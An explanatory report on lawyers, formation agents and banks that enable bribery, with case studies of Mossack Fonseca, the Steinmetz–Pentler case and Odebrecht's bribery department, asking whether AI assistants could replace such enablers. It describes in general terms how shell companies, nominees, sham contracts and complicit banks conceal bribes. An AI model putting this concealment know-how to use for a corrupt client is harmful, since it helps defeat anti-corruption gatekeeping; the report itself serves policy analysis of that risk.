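# Professional enablers of corruption and whether AI assistants can substitute for them

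## What professional enablers do, and what replacing them would mean

Professional enablers of corruption are lawyers, accountants, company formation agents, consultants and people in similar trades whose services help someone pay, disguise or keep a bribe. Some of them know what they are helping with, some prefer not to ask, and some never find out. Most of their services, such as forming companies, drafting contracts, auditing accounts and introducing clients to banks, are lawful and also used by honest clients. Complaints about enablers are old. *The Puppet Masters* (van der Does de Willebois, Halter et al., 2011), a study for the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, quotes a 1937 letter in which the US Treasury secretary told President Roosevelt about tax-haven companies that foreign lawyers had set up with "dummy incorporators and dummy directors".

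AI assistants can draft a contract or explain company law at almost no cost, including for a small firm or a single official who could never have hired a good lawyer. Whether they could replace the professional in a corrupt scheme depends on what the professional contributed to it.

### One bribe and what it needs

Suppose a contractor wants a US$2 million road-repair contract, and an official in the works department will steer it to him for US$200,000. That is an ordinary price. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) found that bribes averaged 10.9% of the value of the deal in the 55 cases that gave both figures.

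Cash is awkward to move in large sums or over long distances. A transfer between the two men's personal accounts leaves a record at both banks, and the police can ask either bank for it. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues describe the ideal as an account that one of the men controls but that nobody can link to him. The contractor also needs an explanation for the US$200,000 in his books.

A company can supply both. The contractor signs a consultancy agreement with the company, which the official secretly owns, and pays its invoices. If the company has no staff, significant assets or business of its own, it is a shell company. The official is its beneficial owner, the real person who controls it and profits from it, whatever name is on the register. The registered name may belong to a nominee, someone who lends their name as director or shareholder. The business that creates and maintains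 the company is a company formation agent. Any person or company between the contractor and the official is an intermediary, including the shell company. Designing the arrangement of companies, contracts and payments is called structuring.

### The seven parts of the service

An enabler can contribute seven things to a scheme like this: know-how, paperwork, names, access to banks, standing, confidentiality, and contact with the official.

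Know-how means knowing what kind of company to use, in which country, and what a bank or an auditor is likely to ask about it. Paperwork is the set of agreements, invoices and minutes that make a bribe look like a purchase. The OECD's *Foreign Bribery and the Role of Intermediaries, Managers and Gender* (2020) describes one of the plainer examples. An in-house lawyer for a Singapore-based company drew up and signed false agreements to hide payments to an agent, knowing that part of the money would go to Brazilian officials. A US court found the lawyer guilty in 2017. The lawyer contributed documents and did not need to meet an official or open an account.

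Nominees lend their names to hide the real owner of a company. This matters because most investigators start by searching the company register. Access to banks is harder to get. A bank is supposed to carry out customer due diligence, which means identifying the client and the beneficial owner and understanding what the business is for. A professional can vouch for the client, or let the money pass through an account the bank already trusts. In the scandal over 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment company, US authorities alleged in 2016 that stolen money had passed through the client account of a large New York law firm before it was spent on a Beverly Hills hotel, private jet hire and a Hollywood film. The OECD's account includes no finding that the firm knew where the money came from.

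Standing is the credibility a payment gains from having a respectable name attached to it. Dutch authorities concluded that the accounting firm KPMG had deliberately audited a construction company in a way that let the company conceal payments to foreign agents, and in 2013 KPMG agreed to pay €7 million. Clients can buy standing more cheaply from formation agents, who sell companies that have sat unused for years and promise that their age will impress lenders and customers. In 2011, a company more than ten years old might cost US$35,000, while a younger one might cost about US$1,000 for each year of its age.

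Professionals also keep their clients' affairs confidential. For lawyers, legal professional privilege protects communications made for the purpose of legal advice from disclosure to opponents and prosecutors. It does not cover advice sought in order to commit a crime, but someone has to show that this was the purpose. Investigators told van der Does de Willebois and colleagues that privilege was among their most frequent obstacles when they tried to learn who controlled a company, and some company formation agents advertised it. Such secrecy can be very valuable. In 2002 the Kenyan government invited bids for a new passport printing system. A French firm bid €6 million, but the government later signed a €31.89 million contract with Anglo-Leasing, a British shell company whose address was a post office box in Liverpool. Attempts to investigate stalled because nobody could establish who was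 behind the company.

Contact with the official is the part of a bribery scheme that lawyers and accountants handle least often. A local sales agent usually knows the official, carries the offer and judges whether he will take it. In one exception, which US authorities resolved in 2013, a company's chief lawyer paid money directly into a Colombian official's bank account to win a contract.

Few schemes need all seven parts, and some need hardly any help. Anthony Seminerio, a New York State legislator, took hundreds of thousands of dollars between about 1998 and 2008 through a consultancy called Marc Consultants. Its bank account was registered to his home address, and only he and his wife could sign for it. The arrangement worked because a state disclosure rule let legislators report income under the name of a business without naming its clients. Seminerio was in effect his own enabler, and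 he was eventually sentenced to six years in prison.

### Three frictions

Hiring a professional has drawbacks for the client. The professional charges a fee, may refuse, and may have a duty to report.

Formation agents interviewed for *The Puppet Masters* charged between US$800 and US$6,000 to set up an anonymous shell company, the simplest product enablers sell, and slightly less each year after that. That is trivial next to the US$200,000 in the road-repair example, but bribes vary enormously. The smallest in the OECD data was US$13.17 and the largest US$1.4 billion. Customs officials took the bribes in 11% of cases but received barely 1% of the money, and a bribe from one customs inspection is too small to justify forming a company to hide it. Because a fixed fee is a barrier to hiding small bribes but hardly affects large ones, cheap help would matter most for small bribes.

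People call these professionals gatekeepers because a lawyer or formation agent can turn a suspicious client away. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues judged that in most cases of misuse the professional was "negligent, willfully blind, or actively complicit". But a collection of completed corruption schemes leaves out clients whom every lawyer turned away, so it does not show how common refusal is.

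Following standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, many countries require banks to send the authorities a suspicious transaction report when they suspect criminal money, and some require the same of lawyers, accountants and formation agents. These reports have uncovered very little foreign bribery. Only six of the 427 cases that the OECD studied began with one. The duty to report may still deter some clients from approaching these professionals, which a count of detected cases would not show.

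### What the official counts measure

The best-known figure on this subject, from the same OECD study, is that three in four foreign bribery cases involved payments through intermediaries. This figure does not measure how much bribery depends on professionals.

An intermediary was involved in 304 of the 427 cases (71%). There was none in 14%, and the available information did not settle the matter in the other 15%. Excluding the unclear cases, the share with an intermediary was about 84%. Each case is one sanctioned person or entity (263 people and 164 companies and other entities), so a single scheme with five defendants can count five times.

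Agents, including sales agents, distributors and brokers, made up 41% of the intermediaries. Another 35% were companies, including subsidiaries, local consulting firms, offshore companies and companies that the official secretly owned. Lawyers made up 6% (roughly 18 cases) and accountants 1% (roughly three). The rest were relatives and associates of the official, or intermediaries whose role the OECD could not specify.

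The small share of lawyers and accountants in those figures may understate their role, because the OECD classified only the intermediaries between the payer and the official. A lawyer who only drafted the agent's contract would not be counted, nor would a formation agent who created an offshore company, though the company itself would be recorded as a "corporate vehicle". The 35% in that category may therefore involve a lot of professional work, or very little if most of the companies were ordinary subsidiaries. The published categories do not show which is the case.

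The later OECD paper shows how much the definition matters. It examined 115 settlements and judgments against companies between January 2014 and June 2018, and found an intermediary in 93 of them, or 81%. Unlike the earlier paper, it also looked for lawyers and accountants who had helped as failed or corrupted gatekeepers, even if they never touched the money. It found accountants or auditors in 40 cases (35%), most often because they had made false books look sound, for instance by giving them a clean audit opinion. The later set of cases leaves out individuals, but the rise from 1% to 35% is surely due mostly to the wider question. Lawyers turned up in at least eight cases. The OECD thought that figure was low because no information was available in most cases about what lawyers had done.

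*The Puppet Masters* starts instead from hidden ownership. It examined 213 investigations of large-scale corruption going back to 1980 and kept the 150 in which a company, trust, foundation or similar entity had helped conceal the owner. Companies hid the proceeds in 128 of the 150. More than half of those 128 cases involved shell companies, and for about a quarter the researchers could not tell, so people overstate the finding when they quote it, as they sometimes do, as 128 cases of shell companies. Because the 150 cases were chosen for having a concealing entity, the figure also doesn't show that 85% of grand corruption runs through companies.

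An appendix gives more useful figures. In 72 of the 150 cases, a professional had set up one of the entities or held a position in it as a nominee, and lawyers had done so in 32. In another 59 cases, there was too little information to tell. Professionals therefore played one of these roles in 79% of the 91 cases with a known answer. That leaves 19 in which people hid their ownership of something without any professional that the researchers could find. This number is not negligible, because these cases were mostly schemes worth over US$1 million and involved senior officials or others with real influence.

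These figures count only detected schemes, which are not a random sample of all schemes. Nearly a third of the OECD's 427 cases came to light because the defendants reported themselves. The companies among them had usually found the bribes through an internal audit or pre-merger checks, and a contractor with a dozen employees has neither. Only 4% of the sanctioned companies had fewer than 250 staff, though the size of another 36% is unknown. Small firms may seldom bribe officials abroad, or they may do it in ways that nobody audits. The cases in *The Puppet Masters* lean towards the United States and Britain, partly because courts elsewhere often did not publish their decisions.

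If skilled structuring works, the best examples are missing from all of these studies, which include only the clumsier schemes and those that a partner or an employee gave away. Cash in an envelope is also missing, because it is too small and too simple for a foreign bribery prosecutor to notice. The counts are still good evidence that concealment at scale usually involves a company and that somebody with professional skills has usually handled it. They do not show how many bribes never happened because the payer had no such person to call.

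### Gatekeepers, and the way round them

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) gave what became the standard argument for holding professionals responsible even though the briber and the official committed the crime. Some private parties can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and the law can penalise them if they don't. He called this gatekeeper liability. His main examples included lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud.

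Kraakman thought gatekeeping worked only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) sets out in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must fail to deter it. The gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it. They must be able and willing to stop it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Finally, legal rules must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

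The third condition is the one that bears on AI. If the contractor's lawyer refuses to draft the sham consultancy agreement but another lawyer will do it, the refusal only delays the contractor by an afternoon. Refusal prevents corruption only when nearly everyone else who could provide the service also refuses, or when no one else can provide it. A licensed profession has some chance of meeting that test, because its members are limited in number and each has a licence to lose. An AI assistant that would write the same agreement is a market alternative in Kraakman's sense, and it is available to everyone at once. If its maker has trained it to refuse, the maker becomes the gatekeeper. It is less clear that an open-weight model has a gatekeeper, because anyone can download it and run it out of the maker's sight.

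Kraakman also distinguished the jobs a gatekeeper might do. A bouncer turns away bad clients, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, and a chaperone watches and influences a client's conduct over a long relationship. The bouncer and the whistleblower correspond to refusal and reporting in the bribery case, but the chaperone has no counterpart among the three frictions. It may be the greatest loss if clients stop hiring people, because it depends on a lawyer's or accountant's knowledge of the whole business, and an AI system that sees a conversation or two has little of that knowledge.

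File-sharing went through something similar, and Zittrain's article is mainly about such cases. Large-scale copyright infringement used to take heavy investment in copying and distribution, so a big infringer was generally a business that the law could find. Networks then let strangers infringe on the same scale through small favours to one another, and the newest software had no central website for a court to shut down. In Zittrain's view, the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against the file-sharing company Grokster had no practical effect on the spread or use of that kind of software. He expected those whose interests were threatened to turn their attention next to the people who write the software.

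The parallel with AI companies is fairly close, but it has a limit. Once a song is copied, the listener needs nothing more from anyone. The official in the road-repair case still needs a registered company and a bank that agrees to open an account, even if software can replace the person who prepares the applications.

### Substitution and uplift

This report distinguishes between two possible effects of AI, substitution and uplift. Substitution means that AI provides part of a professional's service well enough that the client no longer needs the professional for that part. Uplift is what a person can do with AI beyond what they could already do with search engines, public records and services they could buy.

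Whether AI can substitute for an enabler has to be judged task by task. Suppose the contractor gets an AI assistant to write a consultancy agreement that satisfies his auditor. The assistant has replaced the enabler for the paperwork, but the contractor still has no nominee, no bank willing to take the money and nobody to sound out the official. An AI agent, which can take actions such as filling in forms and sending messages, might get further than an assistant that only answers questions, but the bank could still refuse.

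Substitution does not guarantee uplift either. If a usable template for the agreement was already free online, the assistant replaces the lawyer but adds almost nothing to what the user could already do. By 2011, some countries had reduced company formation to a simple online form, and an assistant that completes it saves the user a few minutes. Uplift can also come without full substitution. An official with no adviser may get worse guidance from an AI assistant than a competent accountant would give, and still be much better off than before.

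The effect of replacing professional enablers also depends on whether AI systems refuse and report corrupt clients. If they drafted sham contracts as skilfully as lawyers but refused and reported as many corrupt clients, the public would lose little beyond the protection that lawyers' fees provide by making corruption more expensive. The danger is AI that provides this help without refusing or reporting corrupt clients. Enablers may also use AI themselves. A corrupt company formation agent could then work faster and charge less, but would still be able to refuse clients and would still have any legal duty to report them.

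Whether an AI system could have replaced the enabler in a particular case therefore depends on which parts of the service the scheme needed. An AI system might well have been enough for a scheme that depended on a convincing contract. It is much harder to see one replacing a banker who agreed not to ask questions, or a firm whose name made the payment look respectable.

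## Mossack Fonseca: a law firm that sold companies wholesale

Mossack Fonseca was a Panamanian law firm that formed thousands of companies, mostly for banks and other professionals who passed them on to their own clients. Its methods became public in April 2016, when journalists began publishing stories based on 11.5 million of its internal files, known as the Panama Papers. An anonymous source had given the files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). In its first overview, ICIJ (2016) counted 214,488 companies, trusts and other entities in the files, which ran from 1977 to the end of 2015. Owning such a company was legal, and for many of the owners, ICIJ had no evidence of improper use.

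### Who did what, and who knew the owner

A client who wanted to own a bank account, a yacht or a house without putting his name on it went to a banker, lawyer or accountant, usually one he already knew. That professional ordered a company from Mossack Fonseca, which registered it, supplied nominee directors if requested, and maintained it from then on. The firm wrote to the professional and rarely to the owner.

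More than 14,000 banks, law firms and other middlemen bought companies wholesale from Mossack Fonseca. ICIJ found more than 500 banks among them, counting subsidiaries and branches. HSBC and its affiliates created more than 2,300 companies through the firm, and UBS more than 1,100.

Mossack Fonseca said these middlemen were its true clients and that they added a layer of checking. In practice it left much of this checking to them. In 2015 its own auditors found that it knew the beneficial owners of 204 of the 14,086 companies it had formed in Seychelles. Two months after it discovered the leak, it still could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75% of its 10,500 in Panama. Those figures come from ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, which draws on a second leak. The firm's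 lawyer replied that it had always known what the law required it to know.

The professional closer to the client was supposed to supply the missing information but sometimes couldn't. Nicole Didi, a Swiss wealth adviser who acted for 80 of Mossack Fonseca's companies, wrote in March 2017 that a client had disappeared and she could no longer find him. On this record, the firm was at the very least a careless enabler, because it could hardly turn away corrupt officials without asking for their names. The British Virgin Islands authorities once fined it US$37,500 for forming a company for a son of Hosni Mubarak, the former Egyptian president, without noticing who he was.

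Only scattered prices are known. In 2007 employees discussed charging US$8.75 for each month by which they backdated a document. The firm defended backdating as common in the industry. Graham Maddock, later jailed for his part in a South African investment fraud, paid the firm US$59,000 in 2005 and 2006 for two sets of companies and a service recorded as "the VIP service". That is many times what formation agents quoted for a simple anonymous company in *The Puppet Masters*. Neither price includes any fees the client paid to a bank or lawyer.

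### Pentler Holdings

The case of Beny Steinmetz, a French-Israeli mining magnate, shows most clearly how professionals divided the work in a bribery scheme. In 2023 a Geneva appeal court upheld his conviction for bribing Mamadie Touré, the fourth wife of Guinea's late president Lansana Conté. According to Public Eye's *Steinmetz trial*, the bribes came to US$8.5 million and won mining rights for his company, BSGR. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, half of it suspended. Swissinfo's *Swiss Federal Court upholds Beny Steinmetz’s bribery conviction* reported that Switzerland's highest court confirmed the conviction in 2025 but sided with him on a compensation claim. Steinmetz maintains his innocence and has said he will go to the European Court of Human Rights.

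Some of the money passed through two companies in the British Virgin Islands. Pentler Holdings paid at least US$2 million to Touré's company, Matinda, according to documents behind a US indictment cited in BuzzFeed News's *The Panama Papers May Help Unravel The Corruption “Deal Of The Century”*. BSGR maintained that Pentler was an independent business, but Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, found that a BSGR director had set it up. According to OCCRP's *Switzerland*, an article on the appeal ruling, the scheme used a front company provided by one of the firms serving BSGR.

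TimesLIVE (2016) reported on an email of 16 February 2006 about the appointment of two Mossack Fonseca directors to Pentler. Sandra Merloni-Horemans sent it to the firm on behalf of Onyx, a company formerly named BSG Management Services. A company called Margali was resigning from Pentler's board. Margali was also a director of many other Steinmetz companies, so its departure removed an obvious clue to who was behind Pentler.

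Onyx handled the company paperwork, and Mossack Fonseca supplied nominees. Frédéric Cilins, who represented BSGR and had co-founded Pentler, provided the contact with the president's household. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* identifies Steinmetz, Cilins and Merloni-Horemans as the defendants in Geneva. The appeal court reversed forgery convictions against Steinmetz and Merloni-Horemans. Nobody from Mossack Fonseca stood trial with them, and the email alone does not show that the firm knew what Pentler was for. An AI assistant could have drafted the email, and probably Pentler's contracts too, but it could not have served as a director or provided a personal connection to the president's wife.

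### How far clients depend on a few advisers

Steinmetz dealt with Panama through a company close to his own group, but most of the people in the files relied on an outside adviser. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (Chang, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure how heavily clients relied on such advisers. It used ICIJ's Offshore Leaks database, which combines the Panama Papers with later leaks and contains almost two million entries. The study covered 79,458 clients in Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States, and the 5,711 "wealth managers" (lawyers, accountants, bankers and the like) who had created companies for them. The paper calls the results "oligarch networks", but it started from all the clients listed for each country, and few of nearly 80,000 people can have been oligarchs.

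The average client had links to 1.036 wealth managers, so almost every client relied on just one. Most wealth managers had a few clients, while a handful had a great many. A network with this shape is called scale-free. It survives random losses well because most of its members have few connections, but removing the best-connected members can break it into disconnected pieces.

Chang and colleagues tested this by deleting the three busiest wealth managers from each country's network, one after another. The Russian and Chinese networks collapsed after one or two deletions, while the American and Hong Kong networks barely changed. Chang's team concluded that governments would do better to sanction these advisers than to pursue their clients one at a time.

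The deletions are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. Three of the four measures describe how clients connect to one another through shared advisers, which hardly matters to a client who only wants to hide his own money. The simulation also doesn't let clients replace advisers they have lost.

Chang and colleagues' analysis of 26 Russians under sanctions is more telling, though the numbers are tiny. Markom Management, a small London firm with 369 clients in the data, served six of the 26. The Bermuda arm of the law firm Appleby had 72,316 clients and served two. Chang and colleagues suggest that large firms turn such people away to protect their reputations, while small ones take them on for higher fees. If so, some gatekeepers do refuse these clients, but the clients then go to a specialist.

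The paper also argues that firms that do the paperwork are "easily replaced", because their job consists of complying with local law, getting signatures in the right places and paying registry fees. Wealth managers are much harder to replace, because they work across many countries' laws and have the client's trust. This judgement rests on Harrington's earlier fieldwork among wealth managers, not on the deletions. The data could not easily have tested it, because what the paper treats as paperwork firms are listed in the database as "entities", ICIJ's word for the offshore companies themselves. The judgement is still plausible, and it implies that most of what Mossack Fonseca did was replaceable. Dartmouth's *The Patterns of Elites Who Conceal Their Assets Offshore* (2025) describes later work by Harrington, Chang and a colleague, who used leaked records to study how buyers of secrecy differ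 by home country.

### Closure, acquittals and a conviction

The leak forced Mossack Fonseca, one of the largest suppliers in the business, to close in 2018, after banks began refusing to process payments to it and regulators opened inquiries in several tax havens. Its clients went to competitors. In Panama, the firm transferred clients to Orbis Legal Services, which hired some of Mossack Fonseca's employees and promised the same level of service. ICIJ found that other clients moved to providers in Guernsey, Cyprus or the British Virgin Islands, and that the firm gave out a list of alternatives shortly before it closed.

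Panamanian prosecutors charged the founders, Jürgen Mossack and Ramón Fonseca, and many of their employees with money laundering. Part of the case concerned Lava Jato, the Brazilian investigation into bribes that contractors such as Odebrecht paid to politicians and to managers of the state oil company. In 2024 a judge acquitted 31 people in the Lava Jato case and 28 in the Panama Papers case. According to La Estrella de Panamá's *Tribunal Superior confirma sentencia absolutoria en caso de Panamá Papers*, she found that prosecutors had submitted electronic evidence from the firm's servers on paper, without a chain of custody to prove it was authentic, and that their other evidence was too weak. Fonseca died before the verdict.

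An appeal court upheld the acquittals on 10 August 2026, and Newsroom Panama's *The Closure of the Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases* (2026) gives its reasons. The judges accepted that the firm had a team that only traded in companies, and held that this was not a crime. Witnesses had testified that the firm signed blank documents and skipped due diligence, but the judges did not think this proved money laundering. They also found that prosecutors had not shown that Mossack and Fonseca knew the money came from corruption in Brazil. Not knowing who owned the companies had breached the firm's regulatory duties in some countries, but it probably helped the defence in the criminal court. Prosecutors could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

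In April 2026 a German court in Cologne convicted Christoph Zollinger, a former co-owner of the firm, on the narrower charge of aiding tax evasion of about €13 million through 50 companies. He had confessed. The court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and ordered him to pay €100,000, according to taz's *10 Jahre nach Panama Papers*, and the presiding judge remarked that he had not helped the evaders directly. The court found that he and others had founded companies "factory-style", as ZDFheute's *Panama Papers* reported, and that the companies were never meant to do any business.

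Zollinger's defence bears on what software might replace. He told the court he had mainly handled process optimisation and IT and had taken no part in selling or managing companies. But Obermaier, in *Teilgeständnis in Panama-Papers-Prozess*, cites a 2011 email in which Zollinger favoured keeping a cousin of the Syrian dictator Bashar al-Assad as a client, despite his colleagues' doubts. Even a firm that sold companies wholesale needed someone to decide which clients to keep.

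Authorities elsewhere pursued others involved. US courts convicted an accountant, Richard Gaffey, and a taxpayer, Harald Joachim von der Goltz, of offshore tax fraud, according to Mondaq's *Panama Papers 10th Anniversary*. In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay US$50 million to settle a New York investigation, according to Cota's *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations* (2026). In Malta, the local adviser Brian Tonna and a colleague had set up Panamanian companies and New Zealand trusts for a government minister and the prime minister's chief of staff. A decade later, the Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation was still calling for convictions for high-level corruption in *10 years after the Panama Papers, we need convictions* (2026).

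Assessments ten years after the leak are mixed. ICIJ estimates that governments have recovered at least US$1.3 billion in taxes because of it. Panama now requires law firms to identify beneficial owners, and the British Virgin Islands requires formation agents to report them to the authorities. Registrations of anonymous companies in Panama fell by 63% between 2012 and 2022, according to The Insider's *Панама обязала офшорные компании вести реальный бизнес в стране*, but that period begins four years before the leak, so the figure does not isolate the leak's effect. However, Transparency International's *Panama Papers* reports that anonymous ownership has moved to other places and that lawyers in much of the world still fall outside the full anti-money-laundering rules. The Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak of nearly 12 million documents from 14 service providers, showed that Mossack Fonseca had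 been one of many such firms.

### Paperwork, or the people behind it

Much of the firm's work was the kind that software does well. In 2016 it had about 44,000 active companies in Panama, the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles alone, and at its peak it employed about 500 people. That is nearly 90 companies per employee, which leaves little time for tailored advice. Fonseca compared the firm to a "car factory" that bears no responsibility for what drivers do with the cars.

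Some transactions that looked sophisticated used simple paperwork. In February 2011 a company tied to associates of Vladimir Putin lent US$200 million to a firm in Cyprus. The next day the right to collect on the loan passed to a second company for US$1, and then to a third for another US$1. A loan assignment is a short, standard document that an AI assistant could draft in seconds. The associates also needed companies ready to sign it and a bank willing to direct the money, in this case Bank Rossiya in St Petersburg.

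The evidence that Mossack Fonseca's staff mattered is strongest where a client was in trouble. After robbers took nearly 7,000 gold bars from the Brink's-Mat warehouse at Heathrow in 1983, the firm set up a company called Feberion, which was linked to a man who laundered money for the plotters. Jürgen Mossack, one of its nominee directors, wrote in a 1986 memo that the company was apparently involved in managing money from the robbery. When British police obtained the two certificates that controlled Feberion, the firm arranged for it to issue 98 new shares, which seems to have taken control away from the police. The firm denied shielding the proceeds. The paperwork for a share issue is simple, but this one worked because people with the legal power to make it were willing to do so, even though one of them had reason to suspect where the money came from.

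A nominee also has to be someone the law recognises as a director and can punish. Malchus Boncamper, an accountant on St Kitts, was the nominee director of 30 of Mossack Fonseca's companies when he pleaded guilty in 2011 to laundering the proceeds of fraud. The firm told its offices to replace him and to backdate the change, in some cases by a decade. The firm could also lose its right to operate in a country, a risk employees discussed in 2016 when the Seychelles regulator asked who owned the firm's companies there.

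So software could have taken over most of the production, but not the licence or the nominees. Those were necessary but not rare, since the firm's clients found both elsewhere within a couple of years. It was harder to find an adviser at home who knew what to order and whose word Mossack Fonseca accepted in place of its own checks. An AI assistant can tell a small contractor without such an adviser what to order, but it cannot vouch for him. That matters a good deal if the formation agent insists on knowing its customer, and very little if the agent checks as little as Mossack Fonseca did. AI would therefore probably add most where the human gatekeepers are already careless.

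Because Mossack Fonseca sold companies wholesale, it held thousands of people's secrets in the same archive, a risk that few clients seem to have considered. After a leak from other firms in 2013, some clients asked whether their records were safe, and Mossack Fonseca assured them of its "state-of-the-art data center" and its encryption. Within three years someone had copied 2.6 terabytes of its data. A lawyer for the Steinmetz family wrote to the firm that his clients "were wrong to have trusted you". A Uruguayan financial planner was kinder, but told the firm that confidentiality, the main purpose of such structures, had been broken.

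Some owners had a little protection because their advisers had kept their names from the firm, so its files could not directly reveal them. If an AI company stores its users' conversations, it holds a similar archive, but the client types into it himself, without an adviser to withhold his name.

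## Odebrecht: a company that built its own bribery department

Mossack Fonseca's customers mostly relied on outsiders to form and run their offshore companies. Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction group that worked in 27 other countries, could afford to do much of this work itself, and for about ten years it had a department that did so. In December 2016 the company pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to bribe foreign officials. Together with Braskem, a petrochemical company it controlled, it agreed to pay at least US$3.5 billion to authorities in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. It was the largest foreign bribery case in history, according to the US Department of Justice's *Odebrecht and Braskem Plead Guilty*.

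The fullest official account is the US Department of Justice's *Information*, the charging document to which Odebrecht pleaded guilty. No trial tested its details. The *Information* puts the bribes at about US$788 million between 2001 and 2016, for more than 100 projects in twelve countries, and the resulting benefit to Odebrecht and its partners at about US$3.3 billion. Brazil accounted for US$349 million of the bribes, Venezuela for US$98 million and the Dominican Republic for US$92 million. Mozambique had the smallest total, about US$900,000. The other countries were Angola, Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama and Peru.

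### A department with a budget and its own email

Odebrecht had been paying bribes for several years when it set up the Division of Structured Operations in about 2006. The Division was part of the subsidiary that built roads, power plants and other works in Brazil. Its head reported to a senior executive of the parent company, who approved the bribes until about 2009. After that, the business heads in Brazil and the country heads abroad approved them, and the executive only received updates.

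The Division had two computer systems of its own. Staff used MyWebDay to request and process payments and to keep the accounts of what prosecutors called a "shadow" budget. They used Drousys to exchange secure emails and instant messages with each other and with outsiders who moved the money. Everyone on Drousys had a codename, and so did the people receiving bribes.

The money came from funds that Odebrecht kept off its balance sheet, for instance by attributing overcharges to subcontractors. The Division sent it to offshore companies with no visible tie to the group, and often moved it through up to four levels of offshore accounts before it reached the recipient. Only part of this money was used for bribes. According to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, Braskem paid up to US$250 million into the Division's off-book accounts, and about US$75 million of that went to Brazilian officials.

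### Owners, couriers and agents

The Division could not put Odebrecht's name on the offshore companies, so it paid other people to own them. US prosecutors call these people beneficial owners, but they were nominees, because Odebrecht controlled the money. A US citizen living in New York and Florida could sign for the account of Smith & Nash Engineering, a shell company in the British Virgin Islands that received tens of millions of dollars from Odebrecht. In a later case against two bankers, the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that an American agent bought shell companies for Odebrecht and opened bank accounts in the companies' names, and that the paid owners signed the transfer orders and other papers the banks required.

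Odebrecht used different people to pay bribes in cash. Brazilian money changers known as *doleiros*, who traded reais for dollars, delivered the money in packages or suitcases to places the recipients had chosen.

Odebrecht also paid for contact with officials, even in countries where it had large offices. In Venezuela it typically negotiated through intermediaries, who took a percentage of the contract price. One received about US$39 million after making clear that he represented several directors of a state company and that the money would pay for a bribe. In Peru, an intermediary for a high-level official approached an Odebrecht employee during a 2005 tender and offered the official's support. Odebrecht won the tender and paid about US$20 million to companies the intermediary named, but the employee also attended meetings with the official. In Ecuador, Odebrecht agreed a bribe through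 an intermediary and then handed cash directly to the official. Intermediaries were useful for making the first approach and receiving the money, but the company could sometimes manage without them once it knew the official.

### Why people in the scheme bought into a bank

Banks were the hardest part of the scheme. The Division favoured small banks in countries with strict secrecy laws. It paid them extra fees and higher rates, and gave some of their executives a percentage of each illicit transaction. In return, the executives helped get the transfers past their banks' compliance checks, using fictitious contracts to explain the payments. One Division executive travelled to the countries where recipients lived and brought them to these banks to open accounts.

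Prosecutors alleged that between 2010 and 2014 Odebrecht moved over US$170 million off its subsidiaries' books by paying Meinl Bank, in Vienna, for financial services that the bank never provided. In one deal in 2011, the bank supposedly guaranteed US$230 million of Odebrecht's work in Angola, and an Odebrecht subsidiary paid a premium of about US$23.2 million. Less than two weeks later, the bank passed about US$22.1 million of it to a shell company that Odebrecht secretly controlled, and kept the rest. Its usual fee was 4.5%, or nearly US$7.7 million on US$170 million. The subsidiary recorded the premium as a business expense, which also cut Odebrecht's taxes in Brazil. Anyone at Odebrecht could have typed the guarantee, but it was convincing only because a real bank had signed it.

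How much the bankers knew is partly settled. *Ex-Bank Chief Admits Role In Odebrecht Tax Evasion Plot* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Peter Weinzierl, the bank's former chief executive, pleaded guilty in Brooklyn on 11 June 2026. He admitted approving the transfers, according to Kurier's *Ex-Meinl Bank-Chef Weinzierl legt Teilgeständnis ab*. He also admitted knowing by October or November 2015 that the money came from Odebrecht's crimes and continuing to help for months. Prosecutors had alleged that he knew much earlier that the contracts were shams. His plea covers one count, which carries up to five years in prison, and he had not been sentenced by the end of September, according to Krone's *Fall Weinzierl* (2026).

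Meinl also owned a bank in Antigua. When another Antiguan bank that the Division relied on began to fail, people in the scheme bought 51% of Meinl's bank. They paid US$4 million, according to Vinícius Borin, a financial operator turned witness whose testimony appears in Congresso em Foco's *Oficiais da Polícia Federal chegam à sede da Odebrecht*. The Daily Herald's *Antigua Offshore Bank implicated in Brazilian mega-corruption scandal* relayed reports that Odebrecht itself had acquired the bank. According to the indictment, the buyers were a group that included a Division employee, an agent who managed its shell companies' accounts, and three people who then ran the bank day to day.

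Owning the bank let the people behind the scheme get around customer due diligence. Senior politicians from several countries could open accounts and receive bribes there without facing awkward questions, and when compliance questions did come up, people in the scheme answered them. Virtually all the money flowing through the bank was Odebrecht's, according to the indictment, and the parties agreed to keep the company's name off the account papers. Borin said that US$1.6 billion passed through the bank, about twice the total that Odebrecht admitted paying in bribes. His figure covers all money moved through the accounts, so it probably includes transfers between Odebrecht's own shell companies and payments that were not bribes.

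The buyers still depended on other banks. To send dollars abroad, a small bank in Antigua needs a correspondent, a larger bank that will pass its payments on. Prosecutors alleged that Weinzierl and a colleague made it a condition of the sale that Meinl in Vienna would act as the correspondent. Meinl relied on its own accounts at banks in the United States. Bribes for officials in Panama, Mexico and Brazil therefore travelled from Antigua through Vienna and New York, and the New York leg gave American prosecutors a reason to take an interest. In the indictment, prosecutors do not accuse the New York banks of knowing what the payments were for.

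### How it came apart

The Lava Jato investigation began in 2014 with corruption at Petrobras, the state oil company. As the inquiries into Odebrecht advanced, evidence emerged of a special department for secret payments, according to an August 2019 court order published by ConJur (2023).

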